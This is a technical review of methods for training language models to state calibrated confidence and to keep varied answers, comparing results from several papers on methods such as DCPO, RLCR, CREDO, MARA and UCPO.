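An objective can have the right optimum and still be hard to optimise. Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. If right answers tend to come with high confidence, making them more likely also raises average confidence, which the calibration objective is meant to lower. However, their published gradient treats accuracy as fixed, so it omits the way rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

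Their method, DCPO, splits each response into a reasoning part and a confidence part. It rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness. It penalizes the confidence tokens by the distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the correctness of this response with the average correctness of the group sampled for the same question. When Ma and colleagues removed the split, accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

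The confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because the report that minimises absolute distance is the median target, not the average. Suppose 70% of responses to a question are right, the model can't tell which, and the target is midway between a response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the group average (0.7). The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the best report is 0.85. Using only the group average as the target would make 0.7 the best report, but that version had a worse ECE (0.209) in the experiments.

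*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with RLCR, also training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over each paper's own tests.

| | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
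|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

RLCR improved calibration every time, and its effect on accuracy ranged from a 2.4-point loss to a gain. DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR in two comparisons and worse in the third, so the case for separate rewards is weaker than it appears in the original paper.

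### Stated confidence clusters on a few values

A model that always states the same confidence, like the flat 0.65 in the first example of ECE, can reach an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found that models vary their stated confidence very little even before this kind of training. They sampled ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3-7B. Each model mostly stated one of a few high values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in twenty. The clustering persisted when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

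The clustering limits what such training achieves, but the training can still help. On the full set of mathematics tests, the model's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 after RLCR training. C3RL, another method in the comparison, fits the warning better because it had a lower ECE than the original model (0.281 against 0.344) but also a lower AUROC (0.68 against 0.72).

This happens because a model learns only from the confidence values it samples. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes on each value in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model answers 60% of some kind of question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 60% in the other. The push towards 60% is then 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often, and most groups of eight samples won't include a response that states 60%.

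Reporting honest confidence is optimal under the objective, so this is a failure to reach the target. Even if the reference model were 99 times as likely to state 95% as 60%, the exact target with a KL penalty at β = 0.01 would make 60% about 2,100 times as likely as 95%. Rare correct answers disappear during training for the same reason, so errors in reaching the target are a better explanation here than they were for the overconfidence of letter probabilities.

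Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, spreads out the model's stated confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each response's stated confidence with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that are correct and the correctness of that response (1 or 0). On average, this equals the model's true success rate on the question. Because 61% of the new values are exactly 0 or 1, they draw equal numbers of examples for each value. They train the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. ECE and AUROC also improved for the four other methods they tried.

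### Reading confidence without sampling it

Fan and colleagues blame the practice of sampling confidence as text, which adds noise. If the calibrated confidence is 0.8 and a model states 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always stated 0.8. Gradients also can't pass directly through a sampled number, so training has to use a reward.

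Sampling a single confidence number discards information in the probabilities the model gives to each possible digit. Averaging over those probabilities instead, with no further training, raised the AUROC of the model trained on correctness alone from 0.775 to 0.864 on mathematics, above the 0.831 that RLCR achieved with sampled numbers. That model could already separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the numbers it stated were too clustered to show this. Its ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

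Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

at a fixed place after the answer. Training lowers the squared difference between c and a target like DCPO's directly, by ordinary gradient descent, while reinforcement learning handles the answer. Among the responses sampled for the same question, those whose outcome differs most from c also count for more in learning to answer.

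CREDO's finer confidence scale is useful for setting the level of confidence below which a system declines to answer. On mathematics, RLCR's stated confidences allowed only 15 different cut-offs, while CREDO's confidence readings allowed 372. Among the half of the questions each model was most confident about, 98.6% of CREDO's answers were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's.

The diagnosis would suggest looking for a more direct way to optimise the same target, but it would not have led anyone to CREDO specifically.

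### Which gains survive on new domains?

Temperature scaling transfers poorly between different kinds of data. When Jin and colleagues fitted it on general instructions and tested it on multiple-choice exams, it improved calibration for two models and worsened it for two others. Tulu's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.178 to 0.251. When they fitted it on matching exam questions instead, Tulu's ECE fell to 0.022.

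Their own method, CALM, learns a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary during fine-tuning. It chooses these to spread out predictions on held-out questions as much as possible, while fine-tuning continues to fit the weights to the training answers. On the shifted exams, CALM lowered ECE for all four models. Mistral's ECE fell the most, from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Spreading out predictions helps an overconfident model, but that goal doesn't identify the point where confidence matches accuracy. On matching data, CALM was worse than temperature scaling for every model.

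The evidence on calibration-aware fine-tuning conflicts. In the original experiments, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge fell from between 0.085 and 0.133 to between 0.023 and 0.069, although those school science questions resemble part of the training data. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the four models were trained on general instructions and had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.20 on the exams. Two of them were worse calibrated than before.

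Rewards for honest confidence have the best record, judged by the ECE of stated confidence:

| Training and test | Before training | Correctness reward only | RLCR | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | |
| Mathematics, tested on general reasoning | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.182 (CalibSFT, then RLCR) |
| Programming, tested on mathematics | 0.472 | 0.335 | 0.170 | 0.117 (CREDO) |

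The first row comes from Damani and colleagues, the second from Wang and colleagues and the third from Fan and colleagues. RLCR kept much of its advantage in all three, but the remaining calibration errors are large. In the second row, the RLCR model answered 44% of the general reasoning questions correctly. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 75%. Under the same assumption, the model trained with CalibSFT before RLCR still had an average stated confidence of about 64%, with an accuracy of 46%.

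## Which methods preserve diversity?

A model can accurately report 60% confidence in an answer and still give that answer every time. To keep answers varied, researchers have changed the target distribution, the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, the training updates, and the number of answers the model gives at once.

### MARA: equal probability for good answers

The exact target of fine-tuning keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions, so a rare good answer stays rare. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to even out these proportions. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), does the following with each batch of sampled answers:

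1. Set a threshold, and count every answer whose reward reaches it as good.
2. Choose as the anchor z the good answer that is most likely under the reference model.
3. Change the reward of each good answer y to r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

Suppose the reference model gives 30% to a correct answer A, 2% to a correct answer B and 68% to a wrong answer. Correct answers get a reward of 1, the wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.5. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward becomes 1 + 0.5 × log 15 = 2.35. The target divides the extra 1.35 by β and exponentiates it, which multiplies B's weight by 15.

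| | Reference model | Ordinary target | MARA target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 73% | 43% |
| B (correct) | 2% | 5% | 43% |
| Wrong answer | 68% | 22% | 13% |

MARA also makes all answers whose rewards reach the threshold equally likely, even when those rewards differ. With a threshold of 0.7, an answer with a reward of 0.75 becomes as likely as one with a reward of 1. A low threshold therefore increases variety but lowers quality.

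GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests, using a reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm to which they added MARA. A second reward model judged the results:

| | Second reward model | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding distance | Different kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
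| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Embedding distance fell about as far with MARA as without it. Only the forward penalty clearly increased the number of different kinds of answer compared with RLOO, and that gain was about twice its standard error.

MARA was also tested on language models that design drug molecules. It found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, the standard method, though some of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Structural diversity did not improve, since the number of structurally distinct groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59 in one comparison and changed by at most one in the other three.

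### Preference matching and entropy

Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, want a different target. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model should favour A by 60 to 40, whatever the reference model's odds. They looked for a bonus R(p), depending only on a response's probability p, that would produce this result:

1. At the optimum, moving a little probability between responses can't improve the objective, so r + R(p) + p × R′(p) must be the same for every response.
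2. In the desired distribution p is proportional to exp(r), so r equals log p plus a constant.
3. Substituting this gives R(p) + p × R′(p) = −log p + constant. The left side is the derivative of p × R(p), and integrating gives R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p.

The average of −log p is the entropy of the model's responses, and the last two terms average to constants. So the bonus must be entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. In Bayesian terms, this replaces the reference model with a uniform prior, which avoids counting any preference twice.

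A uniform prior also gives gibberish as much weight as English. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with 7 under an ordinary KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and high values generally mean unnatural text. They therefore use the entropy bonus only for responses that are sufficiently likely under the reference model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

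They measured the remaining mismatch by sampling two responses per prompt and taking the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preference. Their method reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which they report as improvements of 29% and 41%. At two other reward scales, the best reductions for Llama were 26% and 13%. The remaining mismatch is large, since a model that gave both responses equal probability when the reward model favours one by 90 to 10 would score only 0.51.

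These results don't show that the responses became more varied. Llama's measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 despite the entropy bonus, while its average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The entropy values are so small that they are probably averages per token. If so, the entropy of a whole response rose from about 113 to 201, and the bonus may have mainly rewarded longer responses.

### Why another divergence doesn't fix preferences

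The KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio q(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's responses. With such a penalty, every response that keeps some probability at the optimum must satisfy

r(y) − β × f′(q(y)/π_ref(y)) = Λ

where Λ is the same for all of them. Solving for q gives

q(y) = π_ref(y) × g((r(y) − Λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of f′. Whatever f is, the reference probability multiplies a factor that depends only on the reward. The reference model's preferences therefore remain in the result, as Xiao and colleagues proved, and equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions.

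The choice of f does affect how strongly the target responds to unequal rewards. In the earlier 60/40 example, forward and reverse KL both give A 69% at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 forward KL gives it 92% and reverse KL gives it 98.9%. Forward KL preserves more of the minority answer when β is small, but still gives A more than 60%.

A more promising change is to penalise only shifts in the proportions among correct answers, and not gains in accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that such a penalty gave better results in mathematics than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a penalty of this kind with entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in a simulation with both common and rare correct answers. At similar accuracy, more of the correct answers could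 be found in 64 samples with the new penalty. Unlike MARA, it preserves the reference model's imbalances among correct answers.

Developers could also raise β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At β = 0.3, the model kept its original diversity on the planning task PantryPlan and solved 82.5% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut that success rate to 20.7%. An alternative that stores correct solutions and retrains on them reached 81.6%, but with less diversity (0.039 against 0.099). A strong penalty works only if the reference model is already varied and fairly capable.

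### Giving rare correct answers a larger push

A good target doesn't help if training drops correct answers along the way. GRPO pushes up frequent answers more than rare ones. Sinha and colleagues counter this with inverse-probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's share of the sampled group.

The earlier group of eight samples had three "1"s, one "2" and four wrong answers. Each "1" now has a reward of 1/(3/8) = 2.67 and the "2" has a reward of 8, so the rewards for each number total 8. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward of 2 from each sample's reward. The total push is +2 for the three "1"s and +6 for the "2", so the probability of the rarer answer catches up.

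Without a KL penalty, this process converges to a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, the correct answers end up equally likely. With graded rewards, many mediocre answers can together get more probability than a good one. For example, if one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the hundred get 91% of the probability.

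Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid hypothesis for each problem. The table shows the share of these hypotheses that each trained model produced. FlowRL is a distribution-matching method.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Genetic interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

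These gains are large but depend on the settings. The 43.9% was the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and scaling cap, and the worst was 17.6%.

Lochab and colleagues aim directly for an even spread over correct answers in uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO). Their objective for each prompt is

log Z − τ × KL(u||c)

Here Z is the total probability of correct answers, c is the model's distribution among them, u is the even distribution and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO splits a fraction 1 − τ of the total push equally among the correct samples and the rest in proportion to one over each sample's probability. Suppose "1" has a probability of 40% and "2" has 10%, and a group contains four "1"s and one "2". GRPO gives the "1"s 80% of the push. UCPO gives them 65% at τ = 0.5 and 50% at τ = 1.

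On five mathematics tests, UCPO raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points for three models. Single-attempt accuracy changed by −2.0, +0.2 and −0.1 points. The largest gain on any one test, 13.3 points on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four of its thirty questions. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations, which raised a measure of their variety from 0.182 to 0.215. A general entropy bonus lowered that measure to 0.154, perhaps because it also rewards varied wording and varied wrong answers.

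Both methods need a definition of "the same answer". If a group contains eight differently worded proofs and the program counts each as a separate answer, inverse-probability scaling scales them all equally and has no effect. UCPO's weights depend on the probability of a particular text, so they may reward unusual wording as readily as an unusual idea.

### Does FlowRL match a better distribution?

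A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the idea to language models. In its basic form, their loss for a response y is

(log Z + log q(y) − 15 × r(y) − log π_ref(y))²

where a small extra network learns Z. The loss is zero for every response only if q(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(15 × r(y))/Z. This is the familiar target π* with β = 1/15, so FlowRL's basic target preserves the reference model's imbalances too.

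*Beyond Mode Collapse* objects that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to mode-seeking. FlowRL does minimise reverse KL, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that they can sample from the model but not from the target. The claim that this leaves it prone to mode-seeking is weaker, because a flexible model can match its target under either direction of KL. The more serious problem is that FlowRL's target isn't new.

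To keep training stable, Zhu and colleagues also modify FlowRL's basic form by dividing the log-probabilities by the response length, which makes the target narrower. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero when the log-odds added by training equal 15,000 times the reward gap, which corresponds to a β of 1/15,000. Equally rewarded answers of equal length still keep their proportions, but answers with slightly lower rewards almost disappear.

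*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned Z with random noise, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. This is plausible because Z doesn't depend on the response, so its effect on the gradient averages to zero when the samples come from the current model. The learned Z did add noise, and 55 of the 421 steps in FlowRL's training log had exploding gradients. Instead of learning Z, *GFlowRL* estimates it from the sampled group, which made training stable without changing the basic target.

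Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL beat GRPO by 10.0% on average in mathematics and produced more varied solutions. It did no better than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. I think its benefits come from the details of training, because its basic objective is equivalent to an ordinary KL-penalised one.

DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, is meant to approximate forward KL. Within each sampled group, it reduces the squared difference between the model's relative preferences and a target based on the rewards. It calculates those preferences from average log-probabilities per token, which greatly understates how much likelier the model is to produce one answer than another. If two 100-token answers have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, DMPO treats the model's preference as 55 to 45, although the first answer is about 80 million times as likely.

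DMPO improved the quality of solutions to text-based optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference score. But quality is only indirect evidence of diversity, because a model could score well by giving the same excellent answer every time. The model trained with DMPO had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO.

It is hard to check whether any of these methods reaches its target. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* lists this as an open problem for GFlowNets, because nobody can easily sample from the optimum for comparison. If the target includes a reference model and β isn't tiny, the filtering test described earlier could supply those samples.

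### Training a model to give several answers at once

Suppose a patient's symptoms leave three possible diagnoses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that can give only one answer earns the most reward by always giving the most likely one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to list several different answers in one response and reward it for each correct one. In a second version, the model also states a confidence for each answer, and the reward subtracts the average Brier penalty, as RLCR does for a single answer. This model earns the most reward by listing all three diagnoses with confidences of 50%, 30% and 20%.

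They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on programming. For comparison, they sampled three separate responses from models trained to give one answer. With the basic correctness reward, the medical model's coverage score rose from 0.62 to 0.79 and it used 43% fewer tokens. But the accuracy of its first answer fell from 50% to 42%, so someone who reads only that answer would get a correct diagnosis less often.

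In programming, the average number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35, and nearly all the programs in a set were different. But the test counts programs as different if their syntax differs. In the example Puri and colleagues print, two of the three programs compare the lengths of the same two strings and differ only in which steps they store in variables.

This paper also measured calibration. The table gives the ECE of the stated confidence in the first answer:

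| | Medical diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier term | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier term | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Asking for three answers improved calibration in programming but more than doubled the error on HotpotQA when the reward included the Brier term. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability unassigned. The reward favours calibrated confidences, but the model rarely produced totals below 100%, so it didn't learn to use them. Stated confidences also stay clustered on a few values because the model rarely produces others.

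### Asking for a distribution in the prompt

Prompting for several answers needs no training. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, prompts a model for several responses with a probability for each. Puri and colleagues tried a similar prompt on the models they had trained to give one answer. For the model trained with the correctness reward, the prompt raised medical coverage from 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.79 after multi-answer training. For the model trained with the Brier term, it lowered coverage from 0.65 to 0.49.

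Models can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments in which instruction-tuned models gave the same answer every time they were asked for a random draw, but described the correct distribution when asked for it directly. A developer could therefore ask for the distribution once and sample from it with an ordinary random number generator. *Sample What You Say* instead trains models to sample from the distribution they state. It also points out that restoring diversity isn't enough, since a model asked for a 70/30 split is still wrong if it splits 50/50.

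### An even spread is not a belief

The same distinction matters for factual questions. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, A and B, only one of which is true. A calibrated reference model gives A 70% and B 30%, and a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones gives both the same high reward. An ordinary KL penalty leaves the probabilities at 70% and 30%, which is still calibrated. MARA, UCPO and inverse-probability scaling all have a target of 50% each. That is more diverse, but it raises the average log loss from 0.611 to 0.693 because it discards the reference model's information about which answer is more likely. Preference matching also gives 50% each, since it sets the probabilities from the rewards, which are equal.

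A reliable checker avoids this on the training questions, because it rewards only the true answer. The even spread then applies to different ways of reaching that answer. But none of the papers on MARA, preference matching, UCPO, inverse-probability scaling, FlowRL or DMPO tested calibration, so we don't know how these methods affect confidence on new questions.

Measured calibration also depends on what counts as correct. In the medical dataset that Puri and colleagues used, every plausible diagnosis for a patient counts as correct, not just the disease the patient has. A calibrated confidence of 40% in tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on the list of plausible diagnoses. The chance that the patient has it could be much lower.
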